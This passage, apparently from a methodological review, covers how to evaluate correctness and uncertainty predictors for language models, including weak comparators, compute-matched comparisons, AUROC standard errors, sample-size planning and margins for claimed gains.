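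Labels matter for calibration too. On the Natural Questions dataset, Cao and colleagues' own score had a Brier score of 0.160 to 0.181 across seven models (lower is better). Sequence probability scored above 0.25 on six of them, and 0.350 on the worst. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score exactly 0.25, so sequence probability did worse than a constant guess on those six models, although rescaling could correct that.

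If users have labelled answers, a fair comparison uses the same labelled answers to rescale every score before measuring calibration. If they don't, they would see the raw scores, so the table should report those, along with a baseline that gives every answer the same score.

### Weak versions of a comparator

A paper can include a poor version of the right comparator. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, works much better with some models than with others. Cao and colleagues took an answer from the model, sampled eight more and grouped them by meaning. They gave the model the distinct answers as a multiple-choice question, plus "None of the above", and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. If there are no other samples to choose from, the method reduces to P(True).

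On TriviaQA, the new method had an AUROC of 0.935 with Qwen3-14B and 0.930 with Gemma-3-12B. P(True) scored 0.886 and 0.737, so the gains over it were 0.049 and 0.193. The gain was larger with Gemma because P(True) did much worse there. Both were base models, and Gemma may have handled the true-or-false question badly. A researcher who saw only the Gemma result might greatly overestimate how good the new method is.

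The same applies to prompts for stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, a March 2026 preprint by Del and colleagues, compared six such prompts on three open-weight reasoning models. With the first three, the model states its confidence along with its answer. With the other three, the confidence comes from a second pass over the whole chain of reasoning.

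| Prompt | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Check the reasoning first | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Reflect on certainty | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Second pass, plain request | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second pass, check each step | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second pass, look for hedging | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

On mathematics, switching from the worst prompt to the best raised AUROC by 0.062. The second pass requires another long generation, but its best result was only 0.006 above the plain request. If a new method beats stated confidence by 0.03 on mathematics, the gain may therefore come only from a weak prompt for stated confidence. The usual precaution is to try a few prompts on validation questions, keep the best one for each model and report its wording.

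### Tuning only the new method

Kong and colleagues ran the comparators with the settings from their original papers. This sounds neutral, but those settings suited other models and datasets, while the group tried several versions of its own method on the data at hand. One setting was the number of values to which CausalGaze compresses each hidden state. For Llama2-7B, the AUROCs were:

| Compressed size | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | HaluEval |
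|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.830 | 0.899 |
| 128 | 0.881 | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.928 |
| 256 | 0.841 | 0.884 | 0.832 | 0.884 |
| 512 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| HaluGNN, for comparison | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.834 | 0.914 |

CausalGaze beats HaluGNN on all four datasets at size 128, which Kong and colleagues adopted. It loses on three datasets at 64 or 256, and on two at 512. Kong and colleagues also compared five layers of the model and chose layer 20. Such choices are legitimate if they are based on separate validation data, but HaluGNN would need an equally extensive search before the comparison could show which design is better. Picking the best variant on the test questions would add further bias.

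F1 also depends on a setting, the score at which a detector starts to flag answers. On HaluEval with Llama2-7B, CausalGaze had an F1 of 0.800 and HaluGNN 0.632, although their AUROCs were only 0.014 apart. When two detectors rank answers almost equally well, an F1 gap of that size probably comes mostly from the cut-off. Kong and colleagues also use F1 to compare how well the two methods transfer to new datasets, where a fixed cut-off is especially likely to be wrong. Choosing each detector's cut-off on the same validation data, or reporting AUROC, would remove this difference.

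### Different starting points

A 0.05 gain in AUROC is easier to achieve over a weak comparator. Raising AUROC from 0.60 to 0.65 corrects an eighth of the wrongly ordered pairs, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 corrects half of them.

Althoubi describes making this mistake with the accuracy of majority voting. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by an average of 0.035 for four models without reasoning and 0.011 for four with it. The reasoning models already got 95% to 96% of the problems right, so they had fewer errors to correct. As a share of the remaining errors, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.249 and 0.250. An earlier version of the paper had reported the difference in raw gains as a threefold advantage for models without reasoning. A gain therefore means little without the comparator's own score, and percentage improvements on different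 models or datasets are hard to compare.

### Comparing scores at the same cost

Extra computation can improve almost any score, so a comparison should show how each score performs for a given number of samples. Del and colleagues' preprint does this well. It covers gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. Most of the tasks are MMLU-Pro subjects, and the others are GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and AIME.

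Each model answered each question ten times and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 each time, with the prompt that asks it to reflect on its certainty. To measure agreement and stated confidence at K samples, the group repeatedly drew K of the ten and computed AUROC. Stated confidence is the average over the samples that gave the majority answer. A third score, the hybrid, is the plain average of the two:

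hybrid = ½ × agreement + ½ × mean stated confidence

For example, if two samples give the same answer with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the hybrid is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. If they give different answers, the system picks one at random. If the chosen answer has a confidence of 0.9, the hybrid is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.7.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
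| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On STEM tasks, asking the model once for its confidence scored 0.738, while agreement between two samples scored only 0.666. A paper that used two-sample agreement as its baseline could report a gain of 0.072 just by asking the model how sure it was. Asking for confidence would show no gain over eight-sample agreement, which scored 0.755.

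The two-sample hybrid's gain on STEM also varies widely with the comparator. The hybrid beat two-sample agreement by 0.136, a single stated confidence by 0.064 and stated confidence averaged over eight samples by about 0.02. The preprint emphasises the 0.064 gain, which compares two samples with one. When stated confidence was also averaged over two samples, the gain fell to 0.044, because the second sample improved stated confidence by 0.020.

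On mathematics, the reported gain over a single stated confidence was twice as large, at 0.129. This figure is an average that gives equal weight to three tasks, although one of them, AIME, has only 60 questions. Stated confidence did poorly on AIME, and the hybrid's gain there was 0.231, compared with 0.068 on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 0.090 on GSM8K. If both scores use two samples and AIME is left out, the average gain falls to 0.051, close to the 0.044 for STEM and 0.045 for the humanities. The preprint concludes that the two signals combine best in mathematics, but this depends largely on one small test where the comparator was weak.

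Averages hide other differences between tasks. Agreement trailed stated confidence in all three subject groups at every sample count, and the preprint says that it never catches up in the tested range. On four individual tasks, however, it did:

- On AIME, agreement was already ahead with two samples (0.826 against 0.672).
- On law questions, it also led with two samples (0.614 against 0.585), and the lead grew to 0.074 with eight.
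- On physics and engineering, it trailed with five samples and led with eight, by 0.008 and 0.005.

The last two leads are too small to matter. The preprint's intervals include only the variation from drawing different samples, not the variation from using different questions. Each draw also takes eight samples from a pool of ten, so any two draws share at least six, which makes the intervals narrower than they would be with fresh samples.

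Stated confidence predicted correctness far better here than in the study by Müller and colleagues, which found little relation between the two. The studies used different models and prompts, which is a good reason to test both stated confidence and agreement on the model in question instead of relying on either study.

The number of samples is a good measure of compute only when responses are similar in length, because one long response can use as many tokens as several short ones. Del and colleagues therefore also compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b at matched token budgets. With high effort, the same budget allows fewer samples, and agreement among them was a much weaker predictor of correctness, while stated confidence remained a strong one. A method that adds a judging model or a second pass should count those tokens too.

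Cao and colleagues also compared their method with other sampling-based scores at matched counts of 2, 4, 8 and 16 additional samples, and their method did better at every count. This is much stronger evidence for the method than its gain over P(True), which used only one answer.

### Combining the simple scores

A new method should beat the hybrid of agreement and stated confidence, not just each score separately, because the hybrid is also a simple baseline. It needs no training, and its weights hardly matter. Del and colleagues varied the weight on agreement from 0 to 1 and found nearly the same AUROC everywhere except at the two ends, where only one score is used.

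This is partly because two-sample agreement leaves large groups of answers tied, and even a small weight on stated confidence ranks the answers within each group.

A new score can also have a high AUROC and still add nothing to the simple ones. The incremental test checks for this:

1. On a set of graded answers, fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from all the simple scores available at the same level of access and cost.
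2. Fit a second regression with the new score added.
3. Compute the AUROC of both on unseen questions, including some from a dataset that neither regression has used.
4. Report the difference, with an interval from resampling whole questions.

The simple scores should include question features where difficulty could explain the result, as in the tests of early prediction described earlier.

A rough calculation shows why the new score's own AUROC isn't enough. Suppose that each score follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

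AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two scores are independent once correctness is known, the best combination has d² = d₁² + d₂². An agreement score with an AUROC of 0.80 has d = 1.19, and an independent score with an AUROC of 0.65 has d = 0.54. Together they reach d = 1.31, or an AUROC of 0.82. A score that consisted of agreement plus random noise might reach 0.75 by itself, but it would add nothing. The weaker score is the more useful addition.

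Applied to the STEM averages, this formula predicts 0.79 for two samples and 0.85 for eight if agreement and stated confidence are independent. The hybrid reached 0.802 with two samples but only 0.820 with eight. The distribution of two-sample agreement is nothing like a bell curve, so the close match at two samples is partly luck. A shortfall with more samples is still plausible, because Del and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two scores directly and found that it rose with the number of samples. This means that agreement and stated confidence increasingly carry the same information.

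A combination with fitted weights can fail on new data. The six-score combination that Althoubi fitted on MATH-500 beat agreement on average only when the test included MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, it lost to agreement for five of the eight models, by up to 0.039.

This is consistent with the hybrid's success. The hybrid combines agreement with a confidence stated as a number, which was not among Althoubi's six scores, and it has no weights to fit.

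However, this result complicates the incremental test, because a poorly fitted combination is itself a weak comparator. For the model where the combination scored 0.039 below agreement, a new method that only matched agreement would beat the combination by 0.039. The safest course is to report the new method against the best single score, the unweighted hybrid and the fitted combination, and to claim a gain only over whichever does best on new data. A score that fails the incremental test can still be worth using if it takes much less compute than the scores it duplicates.

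### Which comparators recent papers report

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of current practice. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group a model's internal features into 270 units and detect hallucinations from which units are active. Their detector had a mean AUROC of 0.681 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 0.840 for the 9-billion version. This section uses Liang and Wang's paper only for its choice of comparators, because of the problems with its figures. *The Illusion of Progress* mainly critiques grading, but it also proposes effective rank as a new detector.

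The table lists the comparators in each paper's main text.

| Paper | Comparison of samples | Token probabilities | Asking the model | Trained probe | Answer length | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, EigenScore | Yes | P(True) | Yes | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Semantic entropy and similarity scores | Yes | P(True) | In a side test | No | No |
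| Liang and Wang | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | SelfCheckGPT | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Semantic entropy, EigenScore | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Del and colleagues | Agreement | No | Stated confidence | No | No | No |

None of the six papers has a question-only baseline. Only Del and colleagues report answer length, plain agreement, or a confidence stated as a number. Six papers are too few to say how common these gaps are in the field.

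Some of the omissions have good reasons. Del and colleagues limited themselves to scores that need only text, which excluded token probabilities and probes. Liang and Wang score individual names and dates inside long texts, where measuring agreement would require finding the same claim in every sample.

Others would have taken almost no work to avoid. Cao and colleagues already group the sampled answers by meaning, so they could compute agreement by dividing the size of the chosen group by the number of answers. One of their comparators, the average similarity between samples, is close to agreement but not the same. Answer length needs only a word count, and it could matter for two of the hallucination detectors in the table. Kong and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both test on HaluEval, where *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. A comparison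 with length would show how much of their results on that dataset length can explain.

Other fields have had the same problem. In 2009, Timothy Armstrong and colleagues reviewed about a decade of research on document retrieval and found that the published improvements had not produced better systems overall, largely because researchers kept comparing new methods with weak baselines. Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reported in 2019 that simple, well-tuned methods often beat the neural recommendation systems they could reproduce. A year later, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues retested methods for metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together. Under equal conditions, the newer methods were at best slightly better than much older ones.

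## Setting the margin

If a new predictor beats the strongest comparator by 0.02 AUROC on one test set, the gain may be due to chance. Even a real gain may be too small to matter. A confidence interval for the gain can settle both questions.

The usual requirement is that the 95% interval excludes zero, as in Bulut's preregistered test of early signals. A stricter one is that the whole interval lies above a margin, the smallest gain worth having, which the researchers fix before they see the results. With a margin of 0.02, the possible outcomes look like this:

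| Measured gain | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.070 | Real and large enough |
| 0.030 | 0.010 to 0.050 | Real, but possibly too small |
| 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | Real, but too small |
| 0.020 | −0.017 to 0.057 | Neither question settled |
| 0.000 | −0.015 to 0.015 | No gain as large as the margin |

### The error of a difference

The standard error of an AUROC measures how far the result would typically vary from one test set to another of the same size. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ right and n₂ wrong answers,

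SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ is the chance that two random right answers both score above one random wrong answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one random right answer scores above two random wrong ones. Researchers can calculate both from their data. For planning, they commonly use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once each and gets 300 right, and a predictor has an AUROC of 0.75. Then Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.021. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.71 to 0.79.

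If the new predictor and the comparator score the same answers, their errors partly cancel. A test set that happens to contain many obvious mistakes raises both AUROCs. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of their difference is

SE_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a standard error of 0.021 for each AUROC and a correlation r of 0.6 between them, their difference has a standard error of 0.019 and an interval of ±0.037. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would widen the interval to ±0.059.

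The correlation r is between the AUROC estimates, not between the scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) converts the correlation between scores into r with a table that assumes the scores follow bell curves. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, estimate r without that assumption. Their method suits correctness predictors better, because agreement among a few samples doesn't follow a bell curve.

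### How many questions a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a true gain of a given size. For 80% power, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.054 in the example. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the interval and 0.84 so that the estimated gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time. The table shows how the detectable gain depends on the correlation. The last column gives the number of questions needed to detect a gain of 0.02 if 60% of the answers are still right.

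| Correlation r | Error of the difference | 95% interval | Detectable gain, 500 questions | Questions to detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | ±0.059 | 0.085 | 9,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | ±0.050 | 0.071 | 6,300 |
| 0.6 | 0.019 | ±0.037 | 0.054 | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | ±0.019 | 0.027 | 900 |

If a new score adds a small correction to the comparator, the two will be strongly correlated, so a few hundred questions may be enough to test the margin. Comparing scores from different sources, such as a probe and agreement, will usually take many more.

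The manual for the statistics program MedCalc gives a similar example, in which distinguishing AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.9 with 80% power takes 399 cases, 133 of them positive, if the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.4. That gap of 0.075 is larger than most of the gains reported for new correctness predictors over a strong comparator.

These sample sizes are rough. Blume (2009) warns in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve* that such projections are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance. Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers score above every right answer and the rest score below every right answer. The AUROC is again 0.75, but its standard error is 0.031 instead of 0.021, so the same precision requires about twice as many questions. Agreement scores can approach this pattern when a model repeats the same errors in every sample. A pilot run on the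 actual model gives a better estimate of the variance than the approximation.

A test with low power also exaggerates the gains it detects. If the true gain is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.019, only 18% of tests will find a significant gain, and those gains will average 0.048, more than twice the true value. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Dallas Card and colleagues that found many standard language test sets too small to reliably detect the gains that papers claim.

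Showing that a gain exceeds a margin takes more data than showing that it exceeds zero. With a true gain of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.6, about 570 questions give 80% power to exclude zero, but excluding gains up to 0.02 takes about 1,600. If the true gain equals the margin, the interval will lie above the margin only 2.5% of the time, however many questions the test has.

### Several attempts at each question

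The formulas above treat every answer as independent. Ten attempts at one question aren't independent, because a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. Suppose the 500 answers are ten attempts at each of 50 questions, and the attempts at each question all have the same outcome and score. The test then contains only 50 independent results, and the standard error is 0.068 instead of 0.021. This is an extreme case, but most questions in Cacioli's trivia data had the same outcome every time.

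The standard solution is to resample whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, include all its attempts, with the scores from both predictors.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

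Using the same sample for both predictors automatically accounts for their correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the example, the correct interval would be between ±0.06 and ±0.09 instead of ±0.037.

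Questions can also depend on each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses accuracy data from Anthropic models to compare ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on a test of 250 mathematics questions, each given in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. If several questions share a document, the resampling should draw whole documents rather than single questions.

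More attempts per question can reduce the noise, but can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference in accuracy from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited attempts would only lower it to about 6.6 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

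Resampling the test questions doesn't capture variation in training. If a predictor is trained, researchers also need to retrain it with different seeds and different divisions of the data. For example, the probe on looped language models had a gain over the baseline whose interval excluded zero or included it depending on how the software divided the questions.

### The best of several variants

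Researchers often try several layers, prompts or settings and report the one that works best. Suppose they test ten variants of a new predictor, none of them truly better than the comparator. If the ten measured gains vary independently, each with a standard error of 0.019, the largest will average about 0.03. There is also a 22% chance that at least one variant's interval lies entirely above zero.

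Variants of one method usually give similar results, which reduces the effect. If each variant's AUROC correlates at 0.6 with every other variant's and with the comparator's, the best of ten will look about 0.02 better on average. But a search over layers, token positions and settings can easily cover a hundred combinations. The best of a hundred independent variants would look about 0.05 better.

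Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the variant on validation questions and testing only that one on new questions. If they test all the variants on the same questions, they have to correct for the number of tests. Holm's procedure does this with p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one measured if there is no true difference. The procedure sorts the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one isn't below its threshold. That one and all larger ones count as not significant.

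With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005. In the example with 500 questions, the best variant would then need a measured gain of about 0.054 instead of 0.037.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. Chandrahas applied it to a published table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without correction, a standard test would count all three as significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

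That analysis treated the models' results as independent because only their overall accuracies were public. A paired test on the individual answers would have more power, so some of these gaps might prove significant.

### Undetected gains

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two predictors are equally good. With 500 questions and a measured gain of zero, the interval in the example runs from -0.037 to 0.037, so either predictor could be better by as much as 0.037. Bulut makes the same point about the early signals.

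Researchers can show that two predictors are practically equal by choosing an equivalence bound in advance and checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With a bound of ±0.02, a correlation of 0.6 and no true difference, this takes about 4,800 questions for 80% power, compared with 3,600 to detect a gain of 0.02. A test on 500 questions is therefore too small to show that a method is "comparable" to a stronger one within this bound.

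The same approach can justify a predictor that uses less compute. If a method uses one response instead of eight, its users might accept an AUROC up to 0.02 lower. The researchers then only need to show that the lower end of the interval is above −0.02.

### Margins based on variation and cost

*Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* (2017), a paper on medical risk models, develops an interval for the gain in AUROC from adding new factors. Investigators can use it to weigh the improvement against the cost of those factors, so the choice of margin is theirs. The four methods below for setting a margin for correctness predictors are suggestions, not established standards.

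One option is to run the unchanged comparator several times with different random seeds and reasonable prompts, then set the margin at the largest difference these changes usually produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ when there is no true difference.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports figures for stated confidence from a single response, averaged over three models. On the 1,351 mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.010 between draws, so two independent runs would differ by less than 0.028 about 95% of the time. On AIME's 60 questions, the standard deviation was 0.076, and the corresponding difference is 0.21. A margin of 0.21 is too large to be useful, so AIME is too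 small for this comparison.

This method gives a minimum margin. A gain above it is larger than a new seed or prompt would produce, but may still have no practical value. The method can also be unfair to a new predictor if the comparator is unusually unstable.

Researchers can also set the margin at the amount the comparator would gain from the same extra compute. On STEM questions, a second sample raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.020, so a method that needs one extra response should gain more than that. If researchers can run the comparator with the extra compute, they can compare the two methods directly and don't need this margin. The margin is most useful when the comparator's results with extra compute come from an earlier study.

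### Margins based on errors avoided

Users care more about wrong answers than about AUROC, so a margin can also be based on how many errors a better ranking would prevent. Suppose a system scores 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of the same width. The system returns the highest-scoring answers and withholds the rest. The table shows how many wrong answers it returns.

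| Coverage | Answers returned | Errors, random selection | Errors, AUROC 0.75 | Errors, AUROC 0.80 | Errors avoided by the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 190 | 169 | 164 | 5 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 | 111 | 98 | 13 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 44 | 33 | 11 |

The same gain of 0.05 avoids 13 errors at 80% coverage but only five at 95%. If a team returns 80% of the answers and wants at least ten fewer errors per 1,000 questions, it should set the margin at about 0.04. If the true gain is 0.06, the team needs about 3,600 questions to show that the gain exceeds this margin.

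The conversion depends on the bell-curve assumption. Real predictors with the same AUROC can differ in how many errors they catch among their lowest-scoring answers, which a system at 95% coverage withholds. Once the data are available, it is therefore better to count the errors at the intended coverage for both predictors and compute an interval for the difference, using the same resampling by question.

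The margin also has to reflect how bad it is to withhold a right answer and how bad it is to release a wrong one. At 80% coverage, the predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 withholds 111 right answers and the one with 0.80 withholds 98. If a person checks every withheld answer, the better predictor also avoids 13 unnecessary checks.

### Margins based on the remaining room

The same gain in AUROC means more over a strong comparator than over a weak one, so researchers can also require a new predictor to close a certain share of the gap between the comparator's AUROC and the best possible AUROC.

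On a multiple-choice exam, lucky guesses can keep the maximum AUROC below 1. Althoubi puts the limit at 0.735 for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond, assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses, in which case 47% of its right answers are known and 53% are lucky guesses. A perfect predictor would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but would rank lucky guesses above wrong answers only half the time, so its AUROC would be 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735.

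The table applies this limit to four of the study's 16 combinations of model and exam. The last column shows a gain of 0.03 over agreement as a share of the room for improvement.

| Model | Exam | Agreement | Limit | Room | Share covered by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | GPQA Diamond | 0.605 | 0.735 | 0.130 | 23% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | GPQA Diamond | 0.800 | 0.895 | 0.094 | 32% |
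| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | MMLU-Pro | 0.723 | 0.989 | 0.266 | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | MMLU-Pro | 0.868 | 0.987 | 0.119 | 25% |

Agreement stayed below the limit in all 16 combinations, even at the upper ends of its confidence intervals. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the true limit. For example, a model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time, and such answers are harder to sort into right and wrong than known answers and blind guesses.

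Misconceptions have the opposite effect. Suppose Gemma-3-12B was always right on 30% of the questions, guessed on 34.4% and was always wrong on the other 35.6%. Its accuracy would still be the observed 0.386, but fewer of its right answers would be lucky guesses. A predictor that detected the misconceptions could reach an AUROC of 0.95. This is realistic, because the studies of agreement on hard exams found many wrong answers that models gave repeatedly. Agreement can't detect such errors, but a probe or a second model might. So 0.735 is a useful reference for Gemma-3-12B, but not a strict upper bound for every predictor.

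Measuring a gain as a share of the room for improvement can change a comparison. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, majority voting raised accuracy by nearly the same amount for Althoubi's reasoning models (0.039) and the other models (0.037). That gain was 16.3% of the room for improvement for the reasoning models but 9.1% for the others, which had more errors left to correct.

Requiring a share of the remaining room works badly when the baseline's AUROC is already close to 1. With reasoning off, agreement had an AUROC of 0.956 for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. A gain of 0.011 would be a quarter of the room left, but detecting it would take a very large test, and it would prevent few errors. A required share should therefore be combined with a minimum gain set by one of the other methods.

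### Whether a better ranking changes decisions

A predictor can rank answers well without improving what a system does with them. Althoubi compared confidence-weighted votes with plain majority votes in 280 combinations and found no significant improvement in any of them. Five had p-values below 0.05 before Holm's correction, but chance alone could produce up to 14. The smallest p-value was 0.016, and the correction required 0.00018 or lower.

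These tests had very little power, however, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence about any single combination. The weighted and plain votes differed on only 1,010 of 65,576 decisions, fewer than four per combination on average. If four decisions differ and all four favour the weighted vote, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.125. Passing the corrected threshold would take at least 14 differing decisions, all in favour of the weighted vote.

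The stronger evidence is that weighting rarely changed the answer, so it couldn't have changed average accuracy by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy improved by an average of 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 problems and 0.61 points on the 90 AIME problems. If a team had set a two-point margin for the average over all decisions, these results would rule out a gain that large on the tested problems.

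Weights can only change close votes. Suppose six of eight samples give one answer, two give another, and the weights range from 0.5 to 1. The six votes then count for at least 3 and the two for at most 2, so the majority always wins. In a five-to-three split, the minority can win only if its weights are much higher.

The study covers weighting with eight samples per problem, but not filtering, which discards the least confident samples before the vote. Filtering can overturn a larger majority, because keeping only the two most confident samples could remove all six votes for the leading answer. More samples or a wider range of weights could also change the results, and weighting did help on average in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*.

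Despite these results, a better ranking could still help with abstention, which mostly depends on separating questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. A gain in pooled AUROC can prevent errors at a fixed coverage without changing any vote.

Decisions based on confidence should also be compared with a simple baseline. According to Althoubi, Ding tested a system that used confidence to route questions among three models of different sizes. The system's accuracy was 0.36, lower than the 0.40 from sending every question to the middle model, even though confidence may have carried some information about correctness.

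A decision that uses a fixed threshold depends on calibration as well as ranking. Althoubi fitted a combination of six scores on each of three model families and tested each fit on all three. Each cell shows AUROC, then ECE, on the four benchmarks not used for fitting.

| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Olmo-3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
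| Olmo-3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

Calibration was worst in the transfer from Gemma-3 to Olmo-3. If those scores were all too high by the same amount, an answer scored 0.9 would be right about 56% of the time.

Some transfers did less damage. The combination fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as the one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. In the transfer from Gemma-3 to Qwen3, ranking suffered more, as AUROC fell from 0.843 to 0.728 while ECE rose from 0.099 to 0.142. A test on one new family therefore can't show that a predictor transfers in general.

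Withholding a fixed share of answers avoids the calibration problem, because it uses only their order.
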